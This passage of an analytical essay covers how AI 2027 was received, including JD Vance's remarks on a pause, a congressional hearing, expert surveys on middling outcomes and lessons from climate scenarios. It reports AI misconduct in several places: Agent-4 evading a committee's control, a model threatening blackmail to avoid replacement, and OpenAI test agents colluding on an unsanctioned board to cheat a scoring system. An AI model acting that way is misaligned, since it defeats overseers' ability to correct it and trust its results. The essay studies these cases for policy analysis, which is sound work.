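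The experiment would be affordable. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups requires about 400 people in each. With four sets of endings in two versions each, plus a control group, the experiment would need about 3,600 participants, fewer than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. Testing whether vividness matters more with two endings than with five would take a larger sample.

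No study of this kind appears to have been published by early December 2026. Two registered trials cover related questions. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people videos about how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, then measure their support for AI regulation and other policies. In *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered an American survey experiment, due to finish in January 2027, on beliefs about the long-term effects of climate change. Neither registration mentions comparing stories with different numbers of endings.

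## How readers and policymakers used AI 2027

Public reception is the nearest thing to a test of *AI 2027* so far. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to an AI Futures Project post responding to reactions. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI and appeared on shows as different as the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's. Some readers publicly explained what they had taken from the story, and the US vice president said he had read it.

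Like medical case reports, these reactions can show that an effect is possible, but not how common it is or whether AI 2027 caused it, because there is no comparison group of similar people who didn't read it. The reactions also come from a self-selected group. People who finish a long story about superintelligence and then write about it were probably already interested in the subject, and those who gave up after a page left no record.

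### Vance's answer about a pause

In May 2025, Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about AI 2027 for a New York Times podcast (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). The next guest was Vice President JD Vance (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Douthat and Vance talked mostly about religion, immigration and trade, and discussed AI near the end.

Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs. He expected change to be relatively slow and pointed out that America has more bank tellers today than when the cash machine was invented. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, and about people using AI to break into bank accounts or disrupt communications from space. Then he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and added that he had not listened to the podcast. Neither he nor the interviewer named AI 2027, but Kokotajlo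 was the previous guest, and Axios later reported as fact that Vance had read it.

Douthat's last question about AI was whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He mentioned the arms race as a reason for doubt. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves enslaved to "P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also said the church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI.

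Vance did not mention misalignment, the committee's vote or either ending. He also expected slow change, whereas in the scenario AI takes over most of the work of AI research within about two years. So although he had read AI 2027, he did not accept its pace, at least for employment.

### Did AI 2027 encourage racing or make a pause thinkable?

Some critics took the interview as proof that AI 2027 had backfired. Much of its plot concerns a race against a Chinese company that steals American technology, so an official could easily conclude that the main danger was losing the race. These critics argue that if the story was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed, because Vance saw a pause mainly as a possible harm to America. They also think that officials forced to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China.

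Others were encouraged. Vice President Vance had not simply rejected a pause, which was notable because American officials had talked for years about competing with China over technology. In *AI #117*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the answer "a lot better than I would have expected". He summarized Vance as willing to pause if it was needed and China paused too, and thought this would do as an opening bid. That summary goes further than the interview, in which Vance asked whether China would pause but never said what he would do if it did.

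Either claim about the effect of AI 2027 depends on how Vance would have answered if he had never read it. He was already sceptical of restrictions on AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, seven weeks before AI 2027 appeared, he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. The Associated Press report, carried by Fortune (2025), also described China as competing for dominance in AI, so Vance did not need a scenario to learn about a race.

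Douthat's question also contained both ideas that people have tried to trace to AI 2027. He was the one who suggested a pause, and he mentioned the arms race before Vance brought up China. Almost any American politician might have given a similar answer.

Comparing the interview with the Paris speech also doesn't show whether AI 2027 influenced Vance. The speech was about regulating a growing industry, while the interview question was about AI that seemed to be escaping human control. Someone could oppose regulating the industry and still be open to a pause in that situation. The interview is fairly good evidence that Vance had not ruled out a pause in May 2025, but very weak evidence that AI 2027 had moved him in either direction. A follow-up question about which ending he found more believable would have been more informative.

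### The branch in which China wins

Vance feared that America would pause and China would win, which doesn't happen in either ending of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, America slows down while China carries on, but America keeps its lead because the president concentrates the country's computing power in OpenBrain. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, so the Chinese government never gets a superintelligence that obeys it.

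In the fault-tree experiments, people largely failed to allow for causes that the diagram left out. Vance did notice the missing branch, probably because he was already thinking about rivalry with China. Readers may notice when a scenario leaves out a future that is a familiar worry, but overlook the omission of one that nobody in politics talks about, such as a muddled outcome.

Some invented numbers show how much this branch could matter. Suppose that racing has a 40% chance of a good future worth 100 and otherwise ends in extinction, worth 0, so it scores 40. Slowing raises the chance of the good future to 60% if America keeps its lead. But there is also a probability q that slowing lets China win, and that outcome has a value v. Slowing then scores:

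(1 − q) × 60 + q × v

This is more than 40 only if q is less than 20 / (60 − v).

| Value of a Chinese victory | Slowing is better if the probability of it is below |
|---|---|
| 30 (bad, but much better than extinction) | 67% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 33% |
| −40 (much worse than extinction) | 20% |

These limits would be somewhat higher if China could also win after America raced. Someone who considers only the two endings of AI 2027 in effect sets q at 0. An official who assumes that China would win if America paused sets it at 1, which makes slowing the worse choice in every row.

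"China wins" could mean at least two things. Vance's phrase suggests AI that serves the Chinese government, but a Chinese superintelligence could also be misaligned and kill everyone, as the jointly designed system does in the race ending. An American who thinks alignment is very difficult should consider the second outcome more likely, and has less reason to think it matters which country builds superintelligence first.

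People who know the subject disagree about how likely China is to catch up. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought *AI 2027* underestimated the chance of China matching or overtaking America. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its post about reactions to the scenario that many people shared this doubt, and promised a further post with a more detailed case for an American victory.

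The same post makes a related argument in reply to a complaint that the story has only one leading American company. The project expects AI progress to become so fast that even a lead of a few months would produce a big gap in capabilities. If that is right, a small lead could be decisive for either the United States or China, so an error of a few months in estimating who is ahead could greatly change the predicted outcome.

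Max Harms thinks such an error is quite possible. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives his own opinions and not the institute's, he argues that China could be level with America or ahead by August 2027. China would have pooled its companies' efforts while American companies were still competing with each other, and better algorithms could make up for its shortage of hardware.

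The argument continued in late 2026. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who say pacing American development would let China win the race misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the false Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than America. If Vagle is right, q is small and the missing branch should not deter anyone from slowing down. AI 2027 would still have been more persuasive to an official like Vance if it had included the branch and explained why it was unlikely.

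### What readers made of the slowdown ending

Readers also disagreed about whether the slowdown ending was a policy to copy, a piece of wishful thinking or a second kind of disaster.

Mowshowitz treated the slowdown ending partly as a policy to copy. He thought that asking America to pause alone was asking a lot, but suggested that it might first get into a strong enough position to do so, "as we do in AI 2027". This reading is natural, since the committee votes to slow down and things go well, but the good result also depended on luck after the vote. A government that copied only the vote and the concentration of computing power could not count on the same result.

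Concentrating computing power in one company also benefits that company, so some readers, who took OpenBrain to represent OpenAI, saw the slowdown ending as a favourable business plan for OpenAI. Rodriguez and Cox raised a political concern, describing the ending as an irreversible concentration of power. If they are right, most people could permanently lose control over their future in either ending.

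Harms thought the race ending was the only realistic path in AI 2027. He wrote that the slowdown ending "contains a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and called it "an exercise in hope". He didn't object to such exercises, and had written one himself, but thought writers should label them clearly. He was also annoyed that coverage of the scenario tended to bury what he considered the main news, which was that its writers saw a strong chance of everyone being effectively dead within six years.

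Harms wants to push hard for a slowdown, but he has decades in mind, and he rejects the story's account of how a delay of about four months succeeds. He thinks that if humanity reaches 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or causing some other huge disaster, it will probably be safe. He also thinks researchers can now do useful safety work on existing models without rushing to build better ones.

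Two people can both say they support "the slowdown" and mean very different policies. A survey that asked readers only which ending they preferred or found more realistic would miss this difference. Someone like Harms would choose the race ending as more realistic and the slowdown ending as preferable, and neither answer would show that he wants a much longer delay than the story offers.

Even Kokotajlo had doubts about part of the slowdown ending. Wei Dai, a commenter on the scenario, asked why Agent-4 does nothing when the committee moves to cut its shared memory, since it should have been able to predict that humans were about to catch it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection in a reply reproduced in the post about reactions to *AI 2027*. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much worse at company politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 hears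 about the decision. Trying to escape earlier would have been very risky for it.

Kokotajlo also accepted that Agent-4 might be able to talk its way out of trouble. In that case, he said, events would go much as they do in the race ending, and Wei Dai's point would make the slowdown ending less plausible. That would be one of the combinations the story leaves out, in which the committee votes to slow down but still loses control.

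### Arguments about dates

Much of the published criticism was about timing. The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against its predictions, and most of the offers were about whether an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) would happen in 2027 or 2028. It wanted more varied bets, especially on what would follow if the explosion did happen in those years.

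Bets of that kind would have tested the part of AI 2027 that matters most for policy, the link between a decision and its outcome, but they would be hard to settle. If a real committee voted to continue, nobody could check what would have happened after a vote to slow down. A bet that everyone would die could not be paid out, because the winner would be dead too.

Several critics described things that could delay the intelligence explosion. A writer called Yitzi published an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together push it into the next decade. The project replied that at least one of these events could be likely even if each was unlikely. If each independently had a 30% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A story that includes only the most likely event at each step will leave out all three and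 therefore tend to run too fast.

Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. The project considered this minor because the computing power used for the largest AI systems grows about fourfold each year, which would make up for a 17% shortfall in about six weeks.

Steve Newman raised a more fundamental problem with the forecast behind AI 2027, which assumes that AI will eventually speed up AI research about 250 times. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about bottlenecks. If 1% of the work can't go any faster, the whole process can never run more than 100 times faster, however quickly the rest gets done. A 250-fold speedup is therefore possible only if less than 0.4% of the original work can't be sped up. The project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who said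 that AI better than the best human researchers could take over every task they do, but agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments might still be an important bottleneck.

The project's own summary of its critics also emphasized pace and setting. It listed eight of Harms's complaints, including that progress might take slightly longer, that AI companies would release their advanced models and that the story overemphasized humanoid robots. It left out his view that the slowdown ending was unrealistic, which matters much more to what a government should do.

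The title probably encouraged people to focus on the date. The New York Times promoted its interview with Kokotajlo with the line "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", although he told Douthat in the interview that his guess was already 2028. Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, because it left out every unlikely event that might cause delays. He wished it had included a more prominent warning about this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who later reacted more to the dates than to the endings.

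The timing of superintelligence affects which ending is more likely. Harms reports that Kokotajlo is much more hopeful about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030, and Harms agrees. A critic who shows that the story runs five years too fast has therefore given some reason to expect a better outcome. But the delay helps only if people use it, for example to learn how to detect a model that is deliberately underperforming. A missed date does not show that the whole danger was imaginary.

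The New Yorker presented AI 2027 and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" as two paths for AI, giving readers another two-way choice. This one is between rapid, radical change and gradual change, and both endings of AI 2027 fall on the rapid side. Someone who thinks in these terms may ask which camp is right about speed and never compare the race ending with the slowdown ending. The division also leaves out some combinations, such as rapid progress that people manage well, or gradual progress that still ends with a few people in permanent control.

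### A congressional hearing on the race with China

AI 2027 is harder to find in official records than in essays and podcasts. Twelve weeks after it appeared, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned three witnesses about AI and China. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), never mentions AI 2027. A single hearing is little evidence of what members of Congress had read, but it does show clearly how some of them were already thinking.

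Most of them described a race. The chairman, John Moolenaar, compared AI to the space race and spoke of a new Cold War. Ritchie Torres wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and expected the first country with superintelligence to become the superpower of the century. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, warned that America could fail if it let its fears "slow our momentum such that China overtakes us". AI 2027 has no branch in which America slows down and China overtakes it, but the danger of this was a standard argument in Washington.

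Some passages do sound like AI 2027. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that could soon do their own research and development, and Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that nobody would want a model that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. His reply resembles the story of Agent-4 and Agent-5, but Clark meant his own company's experiments, in which a model had threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. AI companies had their own reasons to discuss automated research, so the resemblance is not evidence that anyone in the room had read the scenario.

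Dusty Johnson raised a choice close to the one in AI 2027 when he said that safety and speed seemed to be conflicting values and asked whether getting safety right might make America lose the race. Clark disagreed and compared AI to cars, which he said sell better because they have seat belts and airbags. Mahnken thought that too much attention to safety would "absolutely" slow America down.

Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, had already suggested a way around the dilemma. He said a race depends on relative speed, so America could preserve its lead by slowing China down. If tighter controls on chip exports delayed China by three months, for instance, America could spend three extra months on safety tests without falling back. He also distinguished the commercial race with China from a second race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. For the second race,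 he proposed a narrow dialogue with China, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

Most members accepted the idea of a race, but the hearing produced many proposals besides racing or slowing down. Moolenaar wanted checks on the location of advanced chips, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, wanted to keep both American and Chinese AI off the market until it was known to be safe. Beall asked for a classified programme to test models for loss of control. Jill Tokuda asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of their systems, a danger that would remain even if America solved its safety problems.

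By September 2026, AI companies had taken up the idea of slowing down, which had earlier appeared in scenarios such as AI 2027. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had argued for a slowdown two months earlier and may have influenced these commitments. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face that July, which could have alarmed the same executives whether or not they had heard of AI 2027. To find out what influenced them, a researcher would have to ask the people who drafted the commitments what they had read, when they first considered slowing down, and which other options they had discussed.

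## What experts expect between catastrophe and success

A survey question about only the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't show what people expect if there isn't one, which could be anything from great prosperity to a century of mixed results. A few surveys let experts divide their probability among several outcomes or levels of harm. On average, AI researchers put more than half of their probability on outcomes between the extremes. This is good evidence that two endings leave out much of what experts expect, but it doesn't show how long an intermediate outcome would last.

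### Five kinds of long-run outcome

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. The survey asks them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run impacts on humanity. These range from "extremely good", such as a surge in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction, with "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad" in between.

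The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results of the newest wave, from 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,704 people answered the five-category question in the 2023 wave. On average, they gave extremely bad outcomes a 9% probability and extremely good ones less than 30%, leaving more than 60% for the three middle categories. The median answers were 5% for extremely bad and 10% for extremely good.

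Few respondents were sure of either extreme, and 64% gave some probability to both. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least 5% on an extremely good one. In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

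Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and people already concerned about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good reason to think this had little effect on the headline figure. Among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%.

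The format of the question may have mattered more. Three of the five categories are in the middle, so someone who gave every category an equal share would put 60% there. With the moderate drift towards equal shares in the earlier illustration (w = 0.3), someone who believed the middle had a 10% chance would report 25%. Wording can have far larger effects when people have little basis for an answer. Grace and colleagues cite research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they first saw example odds for rare events.

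The middle categories also combine very different futures. "More or less neutral" could mean that AI hardly mattered, or that enormous benefits and terrible harms roughly cancelled out. An official would want to prepare much more for the second.

Researchers gave weight to outcomes between catastrophe and success, but they disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% said faster progress and 27% said the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but the results don't measure the size of any shift because the first survey asked what would make researchers optimistic and the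 second asked about policy.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute presented three scenarios for AI in 2030 to LEAP, its panel of computer scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers and economists. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The moderate one is in between. On average, the experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

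The institute asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality, so these figures are not ordinary probabilities. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, it first presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after criticism.

Someone who predicts that the panel will split evenly between moderate and rapid may be certain that 2030 will be on the border between them, or may see an even chance of an obviously moderate world and an obviously rapid one. The prediction alone therefore doesn't show whether that person expects an in-between world.

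In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expert gives a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity as a technology of the century. The average expert also gives a 24% chance that its impact will be on the level of agriculture, 11% that it will be on the level of the rise of humans, and 30% that it will be smaller than any of these. The scale measures the size of the impact, not its value, so extinction and flourishing could both be at the top. When the institute asked about value, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over 20 years.

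Many of these forecasts may not be about superintelligence. The median expert thought AI that could outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work would probably arrive eventually, but not until around 2050. An expert who forecasts a middling 2040 may therefore simply expect that such AI won't exist by then. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the independent evaluator METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

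### What an average can hide

The average of experts' forecasts can include a large probability of middle outcomes even if every expert thinks an extreme outcome is most likely. Here are the answers of two invented experts and their average.

| Outcome | Optimist | Pessimist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 45% | 0% | 22.5% |
| On balance good | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| More or less neutral | 35% | 35% | 35% |
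| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 0% | 45% | 22.5% |

The optimist thinks an extremely good outcome is most likely, and the pessimist thinks an extremely bad one is. But the neutral outcome has the highest average probability, because both experts rank it second most likely.

This effect has a limit. If everybody gave the middle categories 0%, the average would be 0% too, so the large middle in AI Impacts' results does reflect probability that individual researchers put there. Averaging ratings is more likely to mislead. If half of a panel is sure of extinction, rated 0, and the other half is sure of flourishing, rated 100, the average is 50. That is the rating of the muddled outcome in the earlier worked example, but nobody on the panel expects that outcome.

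A median can also hide disagreement. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 of its respondents directly about the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Kestin and Soares note that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was so much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

For policy, it matters whether experts are individually unsure or disagree with one another. If every expert sees an even chance of disaster and success, they may all accept a policy that hedges between the two. If half are certain of disaster and half are certain of success, the average forecast is the same, but they all think the hedge is a mistake. Grace and colleagues found signs of both uncertainty and disagreement, since most respondents gave some probability to each extreme but their overall views ranged from very optimistic to very pessimistic.

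### Harms short of the worst case

Experts think AI is much more likely to do serious damage than to kill a large part of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Even if progress is rapid, the median expert gives only a 5% chance that by 2050 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In that rapid scenario, the median expert also gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. AI 2027 leaves out that outcome, because its American government stays intact until superintelligence takes over or the committee wins.

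The same forecasts put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. This five-fold difference is only weak evidence about the effect of a slowdown policy. Progress might be slow because AI turns out to be hard to improve, and a world like that could be safer than one in which governments hold back a technology that could otherwise advance quickly.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. They gave substantial probability to both the middle levels and the top one. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm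 if no new safeguards are introduced.

"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much milder standard than in AI 2027. The Covid-19 pandemic passed both thresholds. If the world recovers from such a disaster, this report counts the outcome as intermediate, even though the experts called it catastrophic. When Saeri and colleagues asked about a future with pragmatic safeguards, the number of risks with a catastrophe probability above 10% fell to five. This suggests that experts see a lot to gain from measures other than changing the speed of AI development.

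### Outcomes and periods

An intermediate outcome lasts, while an intermediate period comes before something else. Twenty years of accidents, lawsuits and partial fixes would be a period if extinction or flourishing followed, and an outcome if life never became much better or worse. AI Impacts asked about "the long run", so its middle categories should describe outcomes, although it did not say how long that is. Forecasts for 2030 or 2040 mostly describe periods.

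Three accounts of outcomes between catastrophe and success differ in how events unfold, but each supports policies that have little to do with whether to race or slow down AI development.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need shrinks. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Organisations that accept a disadvantage to keep people in charge tend to fall behind rivals that don't, and whoever gains economic power can use it to change laws and culture. Eventually people might have too little influence to reverse the process.

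This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, so it could follow a successful slowdown. In the AI 2027 slowdown, for example, researchers solve alignment but most people have no economic leverage left. The natural policies are to measure how far the economy and the state still depend on human decisions, and to protect people's influence before they lose the power to demand it. A slowdown would allow more time for this work but wouldn't guarantee that anyone did it. However, people with trustworthy AI advisers might see the danger coming and vote to stop it while their votes still counted.

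In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. In the second scenario, each harm weakens society's ability to cope with the others, until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. A long power cut, for example, is much more dangerous if people no longer believe official announcements. On this view, reducing today's harms also helps prevent catastrophe, and regulators should watch how the harms interact instead of handling each separately. However, her scenario requires harm to build up faster than societies can repair it.

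Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect a new capability to change little until organisations build products around it, retrain their staff and rewrite their rules, which happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits and monitoring. They want governments to make society more resilient, for example through incident reporting and better cyberdefence. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 includes this kind of concentration, with OpenBrain getting half of the world's AI computing power.

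Their account depends on whether slow adoption also slows AI research. A company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to change. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use. Researchers at the leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The company researchers see more of the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their own work.

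Narayanan and Kapoor describe a state between catastrophe and success that could last. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe long intermediate periods that end in catastrophe if nobody intervenes, so their arguments are compatible with only two kinds of final outcome being possible.

### Why the middle might not last

A serious argument for that idea starts from a world where superintelligence exists and some of it is misaligned. People can correct an ordinary company or government that goes wrong because it needs their cooperation and they can understand what it is doing. A superintelligence would eventually need no human cooperation and could out-plan anyone who tried to correct it. If its goals left little room for human welfare, even partial misalignment might leave people with no control, and they could lose everything they were unable to defend.

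If people instead reliably control superintelligence, they could use it to cure diseases, rebuild after disasters and prevent new ones, so most of the partial failures in a muddled world would be temporary. In either case, the winner could use AI to make its position permanent. The remaining possibility is that nobody has won, and there are several rival powers and AI systems that are only partly under control. That situation might last for decades, but each new model could end it.

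Bostrom made a similar argument about technology in general in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He thought that over longer periods, humanity is less likely to stay near its present condition and more likely to die out or become far more capable. Some experts think extinction could be close. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano was not addressing whether a middle outcome could be stable, but a single irreversible loss of control would be enough to end one.

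In a simple model that supports this argument, each year of a muddled period has a fixed probability c of permanent catastrophe and a fixed probability s of lasting success. The period almost certainly ends eventually, and the probability that it ends in catastrophe is c / (c + s). The numbers in this table are invented.

| Catastrophe, per year | Lasting success, per year | Still muddled after 50 years | Eventual catastrophe |
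|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 8% | 60% |
| 1% | 2% | 22% | 33% |
| 3% | 6% | 1% | 33% |

Even if only two outcomes are possible, policy during the muddled period can change which one happens. Cutting the yearly risk of catastrophe to a third improves the final odds as much as tripling the yearly chance of success. Someone who considers only the initial vote to race or slow down would miss both opportunities. A long muddled period also matters in itself to the people who live through it.

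The model assumes that the yearly probabilities never change. If the total chance of leaving the muddled state starts at 5% a year and halves every decade, there is about a 36% chance of never leaving it. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the yearly chances fall fast enough for the muddled state to last. In the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for rapid progress, the chance of an event that kills more than 10% of humanity rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. This implies a risk of about 0.2% a year before 2050 and 0.1% a year after it. The decline is only weak evidence, because the forecasts don't cover smaller catastrophes or lasting success.

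There are also reasons to think some middle outcomes could be stable. Nuclear-armed rivals have coexisted for decades without a final victory or an all-out war, though that is a short time compared with the long run. Human control of AI doesn't guarantee good government. A dictatorship that stayed in power with the help of obedient AI might be much better than extinction and much worse than flourishing. The clustering argument gives strong reason to doubt that humans could share power for long with a misaligned superintelligence that seeks control of everything. It is a much weaker argument against counting permanent but mediocre human rule as a middle outcome, unless such a future is worth almost as little as extinction, as some defenders of Bostrom's rule believe.

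### The Hugging Face break-in as a muddled period

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents found a way to cheat on their test. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting it. The agents coordinated to pursue a goal that their developer did not intend, but they did not gain lasting control of anything.

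OpenAI let two METR staff members and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, spend a total of six days at its offices as outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month.

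METR has since asked for more than six days of visitor access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records of what those models did and interview staff. Governments could require such investigations whether they chose to race or to slow down. In the model above, the aim would be to lower c.

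All sides of the long-run dispute can explain the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can see it as an industrial accident followed by an inquiry and a lawsuit. Kasirzadeh's readers may see another blow to trust and security. People who expect outcomes to cluster at two extremes can argue that the world recovered only because these agents were not superintelligent.

An event is evidence for one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. Someone who gives the stable-middle and two-extremes views equal odds, and thinks an incident like this had an 80% chance of happening by 2026 under either view, should still give them equal odds afterwards. A better test would be whether serious incidents become rarer as agents grow more capable, and whether the repairs after one incident prevent the next.

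## What climate science and central banks learned from using a few scenarios

AI scenarios with two endings are too new for anyone to know how people will use them over many years. Climate scientists have used small sets of scenarios since the 1990s, and some central banks now publish them too. Both groups used more than two scenarios, but readers often noticed only one or two and sometimes mistook them for forecasts.

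### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Future warming depends partly on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which a climate model cannot predict. Modelling groups therefore run their models on a shared set of emissions pathways, kept small because each run takes a lot of computing time. For its 2013–14 reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name, such as RCP8.5, is roughly the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, compared with pre-industrial times.

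RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, about 12 billion people by 2100, slow gains in energy efficiency and a large increase in coal use. In RCP2.6, governments cut emissions to around zero by the end of the century. For 2081–2100, the IPCC projected average warming of about 3.7 °C above 1986–2005 levels under RCP8.5, 2.2 °C under RCP6.0, 1.8 °C under RCP4.5 and 1.0 °C under RCP2.6.

The best-known figures showed mainly the two extremes. In the IPCC's 2013 summary for policymakers, RCP2.6 and RCP8.5 each had a temperature curve through the century and a set of world maps, while the middle pathways had only bars at the edge of the temperature chart. This kept the charts readable and showed the full range, but someone who glanced at them saw two futures, one with strong climate policy and one without. The IPCC's 2014 synthesis report put emissions without additional efforts anywhere between RCP6.0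 and RCP8.5, but someone who saw only the charts could easily conclude that RCP8.5 was what would happen if governments did nothing more.

RCP8.5 began as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual", as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) noted. Nobody has shown that the paired figures caused this, and RCP8.5 could have been given the label anyway because it includes no climate policy. But the figures do show that writing four scenarios is not enough if the charts make two of them hard to see.

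### The argument over RCP8.5

In *Emissions*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that RCP8.5 generally needs a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, although coal use seemed to have peaked in 2013. They expected existing policies to lead to about 3 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, rather than nearly 5 °C.

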